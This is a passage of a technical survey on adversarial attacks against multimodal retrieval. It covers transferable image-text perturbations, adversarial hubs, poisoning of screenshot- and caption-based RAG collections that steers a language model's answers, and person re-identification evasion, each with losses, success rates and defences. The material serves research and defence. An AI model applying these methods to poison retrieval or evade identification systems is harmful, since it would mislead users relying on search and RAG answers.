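The largest reported gain comes from *Transform to Transfer*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026. Its method, TTA, learns which combination of image transformations to use instead of applying a fixed set. It also uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between two inputs instead of taking it at one point. The pixel budget in these tests is 8 instead of 2, with one changed word per caption. *Transform to Transfer* gives these success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K:

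| Attack | ALBEF to TCL, R@1 | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, R@1 | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, R@10 | CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 87.9 | 36.7 | 14.1 | 22.4 |
| DRA | 91.6 | 46.3 | 17.2 | 27.8 |
| LSSA | 96.2 | 53.3 | 25.8 | 46.0 |
| TTA | 99.9 | 92.3 | 78.7 | 81.0 |

Earlier attacks left little room for improvement on TCL. In transfers between ALBEF and CLIP, where those attacks had relied mostly on changing a single word, TTA's success rate was at least 35 points higher than LSSA's. If other groups can reproduce this, faint image perturbations transfer between different kinds of vision-language models much better than earlier results suggested.

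This comparison does not include SimVLA. At the same budget, Ren and colleagues measured 63.3% for SimVLA when transferring from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, well below TTA's 92.3%. The two groups' results differ somewhat, with SGA reaching 42.9% in one test and 36.7% in the other, but this difference is much smaller than the gap between SimVLA and TTA.

### Perturbations shared by many inputs

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. AdvCLIP instead uses one patch for every image. The patch disturbs the pattern of distances between images and texts in a public encoder, and is meant to fool any system built on that encoder. ETU also uses one perturbation for all images, but spreads it faintly over the whole image. To make the perturbation transfer better, ETU trains it on mixtures of different images and on mixtures of an image with itself.

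The universal patterns for image search described earlier lost most of their effect on a different network, but *X-Transfer Attacks* reports a single pattern that fools various CLIP encoders, and larger models built on them, across different datasets and tasks. CLIP encoders share a training method, which may make them easier to fool with one pattern than the unrelated networks in the older tests. *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a loss that directly disrupts image-text matching, and reports better transfer than earlier universal attacks.

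VLATTACK computes a separate perturbation for each input, but also exploits the reuse of public models. The attacker has the published model and wants to fool a version that someone else has fine-tuned for a particular task. VLATTACK makes the image's features differ from the clean ones in each block of the encoder, then alternates between changing the image and the text. The attacker doesn't need to know the fine-tuned model's task-specific output layers, because the attack acts on the features below them.

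### Is a changed word as inconspicuous as a faint pixel change?

Joint attacks treat changing one word of a caption as equivalent to changing an image's pixels by a small amount. But a changed word can make the caption false, while a pixel change of 2 on the 0–255 scale does not alter what the photograph shows. *Transform to Transfer* gives eight examples of altered captions. In six, the new word names something else. For example, a pink dress becomes turquoise, a baseball catcher becomes a pitcher, and snowmobile riders become bike riders. The other two changes leave broken phrases, such as "a white 10-foot" in place of "a white fence".

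This happens because BERT predicts words that fit the sentence, which may not be synonyms. For example, "catcher" and "pitcher" both fit after "a baseball". Ren and colleagues confirm that earlier attacks limited the number of replaced words but didn't restrict the meaning of the replacements.

If the photograph shows a pink dress, a model should rank "a woman in a turquoise dress" lower, but the test counts this as a successful attack. Many of the successes may therefore be correct responses to a caption whose meaning has changed, especially those of SimVLA, which targets the word that ties the caption most closely to the picture.

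One defence that Ren and colleagues tested supports this. It assumes that the defender knows which word the attacker replaced and can delete it. When SGA's attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, deleting the word lowered their success rate only from 32.4% to 27.9%. An ordinary image perturbation on its own reached 8.3% in the same setting, so most of the remaining damage probably comes from losing the original word, and the attacker's choice of replacement seems to matter much less.

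They also compared the cost of changing words with that of changing pixels. The table shows SimVLA's success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT for text retrieval at R@1:

| Words changed | Pixel budget | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 16 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 69.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 93.9% |

Changing a second word has nearly the same effect as increasing the pixel budget eightfold. Changing five words in a caption of ten or twelve may make it describe a different scene, so the success rate is then a poor measure of the model's robustness.

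Ren and colleagues tried to measure how noticeable the changes are. The replacement words had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.95 with the originals, about the same for all four attacks they compared. But words that occur in similar sentences tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other, as "pink" and "turquoise" do here. A better test would show people the photograph with the altered caption and count an attack as successful only if they agree the caption is still true.

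### Newer models and larger galleries

Most of these results come from ALBEF, TCL and CLIP, which date from 2021 and 2022. BLIP, also from 2022, is the newest model on which Ren and colleagues tested retrieval itself. Attacks computed on ALBEF transferred slightly better to BLIP than to CLIP-ViT, and their success rates on BLIP were 57.2% for SimVLA and 36.1% for SGA. CLIP versions fine-tuned to resist pixel perturbations were no safer. SGA succeeded on 58.0% of queries against one and 41.6% against another, compared with 32.4% against the ordinary version, possibly because this training doesn't protect against changed words.

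For newer models, they replaced retrieval with a simpler question. They showed the model an altered image and its altered caption and asked whether the two match. The table sets the results beside those for retrieval on CLIP-ViT:

| Attack | Retrieval, CLIP-ViT | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.4 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| DRA | 36.7 | 51.1 | 32.2 | 19.6 |
| SA-AET | 37.8 | 51.4 | 31.5 | 19.2 |
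| SimVLA | 52.5 | 70.6 | 56.4 | 45.2 |

SimVLA remains the strongest attack on the newer models, but the order of the others changes. DRA and SA-AET improved on SGA in retrieval but do much worse than SGA on these models. Progress on the standard test therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to other models.

The changed captions make the absolute rates harder to interpret. A model that notices the dress is pink, not turquoise, answers "no", and this counts as a success for the attacker. A more capable model could therefore appear easier to fool. Perturbing only the image would avoid this problem. The attacks on commercial models described earlier did this and still often succeeded, but with much larger pixel budgets.

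The size of the gallery also affects the results. Flickr30K's test set has 1,000 images and 5,000 captions, and COCO's has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions. For text retrieval from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, Ren and colleagues report these success rates:

| Attack | Flickr30K, R@1 | COCO, R@1 | Flickr30K, R@10 | COCO, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only (BERT-Attack) | 29.2 | 53.2 | 6.2 | 27.7 |
| SGA | 32.4 | 58.1 | 8.6 | 31.4 |
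| SimVLA | 52.5 | 71.1 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Every attack does more damage on COCO than on Flickr30K. COCO's larger gallery contains more wrong captions that are nearly as similar to the image as the correct ones, so a smaller change is enough to rank one first. The photographs and captions also differ between the two datasets, so size may not be the only reason. Keeping a correct caption out of the top ten is much harder, and the attacks rarely did so on Flickr30K.

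Real collections can hold millions of images, far more than COCO's test set. The trend suggests that success rates would be even higher there, but they would mean less because these tests accept only one image as the right answer to each caption. In a collection of millions, a search for "a dog runs on the beach" has thousands of good answers. An attack that replaces one such photograph with another counts as a success in the test, but the person searching would still find what they wanted. To measure real damage in a large gallery, researchers would have to check whether the new top results fit the query, as well as whether the original match has moved.

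## One item that matches many queries

Raising a candidate's rank for several queries gets harder as the queries move apart, because the candidate has to be close to all of them. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, however, some points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, including unrelated ones. Researchers call these points hubs and the phenomenon hubness. Ordinary collections contain natural hubs, which appear as irrelevant results across many searches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed that an attacker can create a hub deliberately by perturbing an image or a sound recording and adding it to the gallery.

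### The centre of the queries

The attacker collects a set $Q$ of typical queries, scales their embeddings to length 1 and averages them. PGD then perturbs the item $x$ so that its embedding points in the same direction as the average:

$$c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{f_T(q)}{\|f_T(q)\|}, \qquad \max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, c\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

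Here $f_T$ encodes the queries and $f_I$ the gallery. For a recording, an audio encoder takes the place of $f_I$.

The attack benefits from the modality gap in models such as CLIP, which is the distance between the region of the embedding space that contains images and the region that contains texts. This gap remains even though training pulls each photograph towards its caption. Suppose every caption's embedding has a component of 0.6 in a direction that all captions share and 0.8 in a direction for its topic. Every photograph's embedding has 0.8 in a direction that all photographs share and 0.6 in the direction for its topic. All these directions are at right angles, so every embedding has length 1. A caption and a matching photograph share only the topic direction, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

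Now let the attacker's image reach the average of several captions, each on a different topic:

| Captions averaged | Similarity to those captions | Similarity to a caption on a new topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The average of 100 caption embeddings is mostly the direction that all captions share, because no single topic contributes much to it. The attacker's image therefore has a higher similarity to a caption on any topic (0.59) than the photograph that the caption describes (0.48). If there were no gap and a photograph had the same embedding as its caption, their similarity would be 1 and the photograph would rank above the attacker's image.

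The first row corresponds to a different attack, from *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), that perturbs an image or a sound until it matches one chosen input of another kind, such as a text. In the example, this gives a perfect match with the chosen caption, but other captions still match their own photographs best. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reports a defense that reduced the success of illusions to nearly zero on ImageBind, an encoder for images, texts, sounds and other inputs. The defense reconstructs the input several times with a generative model and combines the results. It might also weaken hubs, which rely on faint perturbations too.

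Similarities in ImageBind follow the pattern in the example. Zhang and colleagues found that photographs have an average similarity of 0.311 to their own captions, while an image moved towards the centre had a similarity of 0.392 to captions in general. The exact centre would have reached 0.454.

### One image for thousands of captions

Their main test used a gallery of 5,000 COCO photographs and 25,000 captions as queries. They made each hub from 100 random captions with a pixel budget of 16, and repeated this 100 times. With ImageBind, an adversarial hub came first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The table shows how often the hubs appeared in this and other tests:

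| Search | Encoder | Gallery | Hub comes first | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | ImageBind | 5,000 photographs | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Text to image | AudioCLIP | 5,000 photographs | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| Text to image | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 5,000 photographs | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Text to audio | ImageBind | 816 recordings | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| Image to image | ImageBind | 200 bird photographs | 5.5% | 87.7% |

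The hub often displaces the correct result from first place but rarely pushes it out of the top ten. In the ImageBind test on COCO, R@1 for the correct photographs fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, while R@10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one item can take only one of the ten places.

Hubs rarely came first when the query was an image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap. They argue that a photograph of the right bird lies in the same region as the query, so the hub has to beat a much closer match. This is plausible, but the test also used different photographs and a much smaller gallery, which may have contributed.

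### Hubs for one topic

Because a result that appears in every search is easy to notice, Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for single topics by averaging only the captions on that topic. Hubs for a chosen word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing it, while hubs for small clusters of captions with similar meanings ranked first for every caption in their cluster. Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their average is further from each caption than the average of a cluster is.

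The cluster hubs were not very stealthy, though, because they also ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated captions. This was more than 2,000 captions, about twenty times as many as the strongest natural hub attracted.

Search engines can correct for natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, querybank normalisation. It keeps a bank of typical queries and marks items down if they are similar to many of them. If an item has similarity $s$ to the user's query and similarities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ to its closest queries in the bank, its new score is

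$$\frac{\exp(\beta s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\beta p_k)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The method applies it only when the top result for the user's query also comes first for some query in the bank. With $\beta = 10$ and three bank queries, the scores might be these:

| Item | Similarity to the query | Similarities to the bank | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photograph | 0.31 | 0.31, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.89 |
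| General hub | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Topic hub | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.91 |

The general hub drops below the photograph, but the topic hub stays above it because the bank has only one query on its topic.

The experiments gave the same result. The correction reduced the share of captions for which a general hub came first from 85.1% to 0%, and slightly improved search in the clean gallery. Cluster hubs still came first for 95.3% of their own captions, while their share of unrelated captions fell from 8.6% to 0.1%. The correction therefore made these hubs harder to notice but did not stop them. It also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to update its calculations whenever someone adds an item. If the system updates them only occasionally, a new hub works until the next update.

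Processing the images instead, for example with JPEG compression or blurring, lowered R@1 on clean galleries by 14.1% on average. Hubs that the researchers had optimised to withstand this processing still ranked first for 24.6% of captions.

### Finding hubs by counting

An operator can also search for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the first 20 results. In a gallery of 5,000, the average item should appear in 0.4% of these lists. The detector also checks whether an item appears for queries on many unrelated topics, since a relevant item usually appears for only a few.

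Researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections with about 5,000 items. Nine of the hubs ranked among the ten most suspicious items, and all ten ranked in the top 20. Topic hubs were harder to find. When the collection also contained 15 harmless general hubs, these filled the top of the list and hid all ten topic hubs. A scan that used only queries on the right topic found all ten, but an operator who doesn't know the topic has to scan many topics.

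These detection rates are probably optimistic. Habler and colleagues optimised the planted hubs directly as vectors. A perturbed image usually doesn't reach the centre, so it should stand out less. They also leave to later work an attacker who adapts to the detector, perhaps by matching fewer queries.

### Pages and pictures retrieved for a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection and passes the top results to a language model, which uses them to answer the user's question. Some RAG systems store each document page as a screenshot, so an attacker can perturb the screenshot's pixels.

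Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether one altered page could match many questions, using about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They started from pages that were among the least relevant to the test questions and optimised each for about 30,000 other questions. With DSE, a retriever that stores one vector per page, a single altered page came first for 11.8% of new questions and reached the top ten for 41.9%. With ColPali, which stores many vectors per page, the figures were 10.3% and 26.4%. A page optimised for ten similar questions known in advance came first every time with both retrievers. Matching many new questions required visible noise, but much smaller changes were enough for a few known ones.

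Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, limited the change to 8 on the 0–255 scale and used a collection of 1,000 pages. They made some pages for one question and others for any question:

| Retriever | Right page first, no attack | One question: first | One question: top five | Any question: first | Any question: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
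| ColPali | 67% | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 58% | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

The ranges cover three language models because the perturbation also had to influence the answer. The results for one question come from five attempts per combination, so 60% means three successes.

Shereen and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to its modality gap, which is much smaller in the other two models. The reason may partly be that CLIP is bad at this task: it ranks the right page first for only 21% of questions, so a planted page has little competition. ColPali's scoring rule also helps it resist the attack, by comparing each part of the question with the part of the page that fits it best. When the researchers used an average instead of the best match, the planted page came first for 25% of questions, up from 0%.

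They describe ColPali and GME as robust to pages made to work for any question. For ColPali, this holds only under the conditions they tested, since Zhuang and colleagues put an altered page first for 10.3% of questions in a far larger collection. That attack allowed visible changes, optimised for longer, used far more questions and only needed to affect the search, not the answer.

An attacker who plants text also benefits when the correct results match the query poorly. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) used photographs to search 25,000 COCO captions. A planted text with five optimised tokens ranked first for every photograph it targeted, which the paper attributes to the low similarity between photographs and their correct captions.

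Many collections store images with captions, so an attacker can use the text as well. Shereen and colleagues point out that a caption can repeat the expected question. In *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), a planted entry for one question ranked first in 88.8% of cases and the original entry in 8.8%. An entry meant for all questions ranked first in over 90% of cases. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) left the images unchanged and added one false caption per question. The search returned the false caption for more than 35% of questions on one dataset and up to 90% on another, depending on the retriever.

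Rewording the questions was mostly useless as a defence in Shereen and colleagues' tests. It left the retrieval rates unchanged, except that pages aimed at one question came first on ColPali in 20% of cases instead of 60%. They also had small vision-language models judge whether the retrieved page was relevant. Two of the three judges rejected nearly all the planted pages, until the researchers optimised the pages against the judge as well. They conclude that judges don't make the system more robust, which seems too pessimistic. A page optimised against one judge did not fool the others, so a judge unknown to the attacker could still help.

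### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker can easily add an item where users supply the content, as on shopping sites and social media, or where a system collects pages from the web. Adding one to a company's internal collection usually requires an insider.

For a general hub, the attacker also needs typical queries. A hundred are enough if they resemble the real ones. Hubs made from COCO captions ranked first for 85.1% of COCO captions. The rate fell to 35.8% for hubs made from video captions, 10.6% for sound captions and 4.8% for texts about birds. Even 4.8% is 1,200 captions, far more than any natural hub attracted. Zhuang and colleagues saw a similar spread when they moved their Wikipedia page into ten other collections. On DSE, the page reached the top five for between 0.06% and 69% of questions, depending on the collection. The rates could also be different in practice because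 COCO captions are full sentences, while many people search with two or three words.

The attack's success depends most on knowing the target's encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested hubs on each of four encoders after computing them on the other three. The hubs ranked first for about 77% of captions on ImageBind and 76% on one version of OpenCLIP, but these two share the core of their image encoder, and each was among the three used to compute hubs for the other. On the remaining two encoders, the rate was at most 0.2%. Shereen and colleagues' pages never reached the top five on a retriever they had not used in the optimisation.

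Many services build on the same few public encoders. Zhang and colleagues attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a database company, that runs on the company's own variant of CLIP. Hubs computed on a public version of CLIP reached the top five results for 31.7% of queries, although the gallery held only 200 images.

An attacker who targets only one question may not need the encoder. Shereen and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to create an image for a given question. The image ranked first in all five attempts on CLIP and GME, and in three of five on ColPali, probably because it contained relevant text. *Vis-Poison* (2026) takes a genuine picture that answers the question and uses an image editor to make it support a false answer. Such an image is close to the query because it is about the same subject, so a detector that looks for items that match unusually many queries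 is unlikely to flag it.

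## Breaking identity matches in person re-identification

In re-ID, the attacker usually wants a picture to stop matching other pictures of the person it shows, whereas a hub matches far too many queries. The ranking losses described earlier also work here, but the correct results all show the same person.

### No class to leave

Researchers call people who weren't in the training data an open set of identities. As explained earlier, attacking the classifier used in training doesn't reliably separate two pictures of such a person. In *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the direction of the gradient. The classifier's score for training person $k$ is $w_k^{\top} f(x)$ plus a constant, where $f(x)$ is the embedding and $w_k$ is a fixed vector for that person. Lowering the score pushes the embedding away from $w_k$, which represents someone other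 than the person in the picture.

Suppose an embedding has two components, 0.6 for a red jacket and 0.8 for a backpack, and the most similar training person wore a red jacket, so $w_k$ is (1, 0). The attack can remove the jacket component and change the predicted class. But the new embedding, (0, 0.8), still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the old one because the backpack component is unchanged, so other pictures of the same person may still rank first.

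*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on the classifier with attacks on the distances between embeddings. It tested both on Market-1501, a standard dataset of 1,501 pedestrians filmed by six cameras. With a perturbation budget of 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the classifier attack lowered the mAP of a ResNet-50 from 77.5% to 52.9%, while the distance attack lowered it to 0.4%.

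### Evading a match and matching someone else

The metric attack of Bai and colleagues changes gallery pictures. For a query $p$ and a gallery picture $x$, it uses the distance

$$d(p, x+\delta) = \|f(p) - f(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

To evade a match, the attacker maximises this distance for pictures of the person in the query. To make someone else appear as that person, the attacker minimises it for pictures of the other person. The attacker can optimise either goal with FGSM or an iterative method like PGD. In one example, the similarity of a correct match fell from 0.829 to 0.105, and the similarity of a wrong match rose from 0.120 to 0.803.

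An attacker can evade a match by moving a picture's embedding away from the person's other pictures in any of many directions, whereas impersonation requires moving it towards one particular person. A picture that evades a match will still match someone else, but the attacker doesn't choose whom.

Zheng and colleagues change the query instead, because a gallery can hold millions of pictures and a search has only one query. Their attacker must be able to tamper with the picture an operator searches with, while changing the gallery requires access to the stored camera images. The metric attack also assumes that the attacker knows the query, because it computes distance from the query.

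Perturbations computed on one network also weakened others, but much less. Those made on the ResNet-50 left two other standard networks with an mAP of 22–26% at best, and two more elaborate re-ID models with 31% and 38%. Attacks computed on three surrogate networks together transferred better, reducing the ResNet-50's mAP to about 15%, compared with 22% for the best single surrogate. Bai and colleagues also found that the attack is weaker when the system ranks pictures by a different distance measure from the attacker's.

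### Pushing a picture away from itself

An attacker may have only the picture to be changed, with no other picture of the person to push it away from. The opposite-direction feature attack (ODFA) of Zheng and colleagues uses the picture's own embedding. It scales the clean and perturbed embeddings to length 1, giving $u$ and $u'$, and minimises

$$\|u' + u\|_2^2$$

This is zero when the perturbed embedding points in the opposite direction to the clean one. The attacked ResNet-50 can't produce such an embedding, because its pooled features are averages of non-negative values and the cosine similarity therefore can't drop below zero. But an embedding at right angles to the original is enough to lose the matches.

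The table shows R@1 on Market-1501, which was 88.6% for clean queries. The first three attacks act on the classifier.

| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.0% | 38.8% | 8.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 61.2% | 28.1% | 10.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely training person | 69.6% | 29.9% | 4.9% |
| ODFA | 53.6% | 11.0% | 0.7% |

ODFA has no advantage at a budget of 2, where R@1 stays above 81% under all four attacks. It is also not clearly better than the others on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classification task.

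Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, use a more direct loss. Their self-metric attack maximises the distance between the perturbed picture and the clean one:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Like the first term of Co-Attack's loss, this loss has zero gradient at the clean picture. Its gradient is $2J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, and the two embeddings are equal when there is no perturbation. For example, if changing a single pixel by $\delta$ moves the embedding by $3\delta$, the squared distance is $9\delta^2$ and its slope is $18\delta$. The slope is zero at $\delta=0$, so an attack that starts there never moves, even though a step in either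 direction would increase the distance. The self-metric attack therefore adds random noise within the budget first to get a nonzero gradient, and then takes gradient steps away from the clean picture. Pushing away from a different picture of the same person doesn't have this problem, because the distance isn't zero at the start.

ODFA should have the same problem, since for vectors of length 1

$$\|u'+u\|_2^2 = 4 - \|u'-u\|_2^2$$

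Minimising one side therefore maximises the distance on the other, which is what the self-metric attack does. Zheng and colleagues give a non-zero gradient for the first step, but their formula leaves out the effect of scaling the embedding to length 1. A step along this gradient mainly shortens the embedding, which doesn't change cosine similarity.

This may explain ODFA's results when Bouniot and colleagues tested it. They attacked Market-1501 queries with a budget of 5 and report these mAP scores (%) for a ResNet-50 with two training losses and two distance measures. "Single guide" is the iterative metric attack, which pushes the query away from one other picture of the same person.

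| Training loss and distance | Clean | ODFA | Single guide | Self-metric | Furthest-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, Euclidean | 67.7 | 25.7 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Triplet, cosine | 67.2 | 63.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Classification, Euclidean | 76.0 | 43.7 | 3.20 | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| Classification, cosine | 77.5 | 75.7 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

ODFA barely affected the models that use cosine similarity. Zheng and colleagues also used cosine similarity and measured much larger drops, so the result probably depends on the attack's implementation. A later version of their work appeared in a journal as *U-Turn* (2023).

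The self-metric attack matches the single-guide attack without needing a second picture. Most of the differences between the last three columns don't matter in practice, because several of these attacks push mAP down to or below the level of a random ranking. That level is about 0.15% for a person with 20 pictures in a gallery of 19,732.

### When the gallery holds several pictures of the person

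To evade a search, the attacker must move every correct picture out of the top results, but pushing the query away from one can bring it closer to another. Suppose the query's embedding is at (0, 0) and the gallery has two pictures of the same person, A at (1, 0) and B at (−1, 0). The nearest stranger is at (0, −2), and the perturbation budget lets the query move by 1.8. Moving it directly away from A, to (−1.8, 0), leaves it 0.8 from B and about 2.7 from the stranger, so B still ranks above the stranger. Moving it to (0, −1.8) instead puts it 0.2 from the stranger and about 2.1 from both A and B, so the stranger ranks above both correct pictures.

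| Query's position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to the stranger | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), unperturbed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | A or B |
| (−1.8, 0), away from A | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 | B |
| (0, −1.8), towards the stranger | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | The stranger |

If the gallery contained only A, moving away from A would succeed, because the stranger would then rank first. With B also in the gallery, the same move makes the match closer than before.

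Bouniot and colleagues use the triangle inequality to show when it is enough to push the query away from one picture. After the attacker pushes the query away from picture $g$, the query's distance to another picture $x_j$ of the same person is at least its distance to $g$ minus the distance between $g$ and $x_j$. In the example, this is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, which equals the distance to B. Pushing away from one picture therefore works well if the person's pictures lie close together, but poorly if they are spread out, as they may be when cameras film the person from the front and the back.

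Their furthest-negative attack uses all the pictures available to the attacker. With $P$ for other pictures of the same person and $N$ for pictures of one other person, it solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{g \in P} d\big(f(x+\delta), f(g)\big) - \sum_{g \in N} d\big(f(x+\delta), f(g)\big)$$

subject to the usual budget. The other person is the one whose average embedding lies farthest from the query. A nearer stranger can be enough to take first place, as in the example, but moving towards the farthest one does more damage to the whole ranking. In the experiments, it consistently worked better than moving towards a random person.

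Pushing alone worked better than pulling alone below a budget of 5, and pulling worked better above it. A small pull may leave the query among pictures of the right person, while a large push may send it into an empty region where its old matches are still the nearest. Combining the two always worked best, and took 310 seconds for all 3,368 queries, compared with 250 for the self-metric attack.

An attacker who changes the gallery faces a similar problem. If a person has five pictures there and the attacker sends four to the bottom of the ranking, average precision falls from 1 to about 0.2, but the fifth picture still comes first and R@1 doesn't change. Bai and colleagues got their near-zero mAP by altering every gallery picture of each person.

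### Deep mis-ranking

The attacks so far optimise every picture separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, instead train a generator network that produces a perturbation for a new picture in one pass. Its main loss reverses the triplet loss. For each perturbed picture $a$ in a training batch, with $p$ ranging over pictures of the same person and $n$ over pictures of other people, it is

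$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_a \Big[\max_{n} \|f(a)-f(n)\|_2^2 - \min_{p} \|f(a)-f(p)\|_2^2 + m\Big]_+$$

where $m$ is the margin and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a picture has squared distances of 0.2 and 0.5 to its matches and 1.1 and 1.6 to two strangers, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.7. If training moves the matches to 1.5 and 1.8 and the strangers to 0.9 and 1.2, the loss is 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.3 = 0. It reaches zero only when every stranger is closer than every match, which is far more than the attacker needs for first place.

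The full objective adds three other losses:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + L_{\mathrm{class}} + \zeta L_{\mathrm{rank}} + \eta\,(1 - S)$$

$L_{\mathrm{GAN}}$ comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell clean pictures from perturbed ones while the generator learns to fool it. $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ pushes the classification of the perturbed picture towards wrong people in the training set, mostly the least likely one. $S$ measures how similar the clean and perturbed pictures look by comparing their contrast and structure at several scales. $\zeta$ and $\eta$ are weights.

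The discriminator processes the image at three sizes and combines the resulting features. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a common single-scale design, the attack became weaker and R@1 rose from 24.4% to 53.3% at a budget of 10. The ranking loss also strengthened the attack. At a budget of 16, R@1 was 13.7% with their classification loss alone, 4.5% with the ranking loss alone, and 1.4% with both.

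The next table gives results for six re-ID models at a budget of 16. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the attack. CUHK03 is another pedestrian dataset, with 1,467 people.

| Model | Market-1501, R@1 | Market-1501, mAP | CUHK03, R@1 | CUHK03, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE (ResNet-50) | 83.1 → 3.7 | 63.3 → 4.4 | 24.9 → 0.4 | 24.5 → 0.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.9 → 1.2 | 73.7 → 1.3 | 48.4 → 0.0 | (see below) |
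| Mudeep | 73.0 → 1.7 | 49.9 → 1.8 | 32.1 → 0.1 | 30.1 → 0.3 |
| AlignedReID | 91.8 → 1.4 | 79.1 → 2.3 | 61.5 → 1.4 | 59.6 → 2.1 |
| PCB | 88.6 → 5.0 | 70.7 → 4.3 | 50.6 → 0.2 | 48.6 → 0.8 |
| HACNN | 90.6 → 0.9 | 75.3 → 1.5 | 48.0 → 0.1 | 47.6 → 0.4 |

The published numbers contain some errors, though none changes the overall result. DenseNet-121's clean mAP on CUHK03 appears as 84.0, which can't be right when 30% of its queries had no correct result in the top ten. AlignedReID's attacked scores at ranks 1, 5 and 10 are identical on the two datasets, which suggests a copying mistake. Wang and colleagues also say that every R@1 fell below 3.9%, but PCB's fell only to 5.0% on Market-1501.

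The generator is fast, but its attacks are no stronger than those made by optimising each picture. It cut the ResNet-50's mAP to 4.4% at a budget of 16, whereas the self-metric attack cut another ResNet-50's to 2.3% or less at a budget of 5. The generator's strength also depends heavily on the budget. AlignedReID's R@1 was 1.4% at a budget of 16 but 24.4% at 10.

### Choosing how many pixels to change

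Deep mis-ranking can limit the perturbation to a set number of pixels, $k$. The discriminator gives every pixel a score, and a softmax with added random noise turns the scores into probabilities. The attack keeps the perturbation only at the $k$ most probable pixels.

This selection, like a rank or a hash code, has no useful gradient, so the method computes gradients through the probabilities instead. For example, if $k=2$ and four pixels have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the method perturbs only the first two, but the gradient also reaches the third and fourth, so training can raise their scores.

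Wang and colleagues tested this on AlignedReID, first with the usual budget and then with stronger changes to fewer pixels. The figures are R@1 after the attack:

| Share of pixels changed | Usual budget | Stronger changes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4% | |
| 1/2 | 39.3% | |
| 1/4 | 72.7% | 0.3% |
| 1/8 | | 0.6% |
| 1/16 | | 8.2% |
| 1/32 | | 59.4% |
| 1/64 | | 75.5% |

The paper concludes that changing half the pixels is enough for a full attack, and that stronger changes reduce this to 1/32. Its table doesn't support either claim, since the model still ranks the right person first for 39.3% of queries in the first case and 59.4% in the second. A sixteenth of the pixels is a more realistic minimum, but it also requires stronger changes, whose size the paper doesn't specify.

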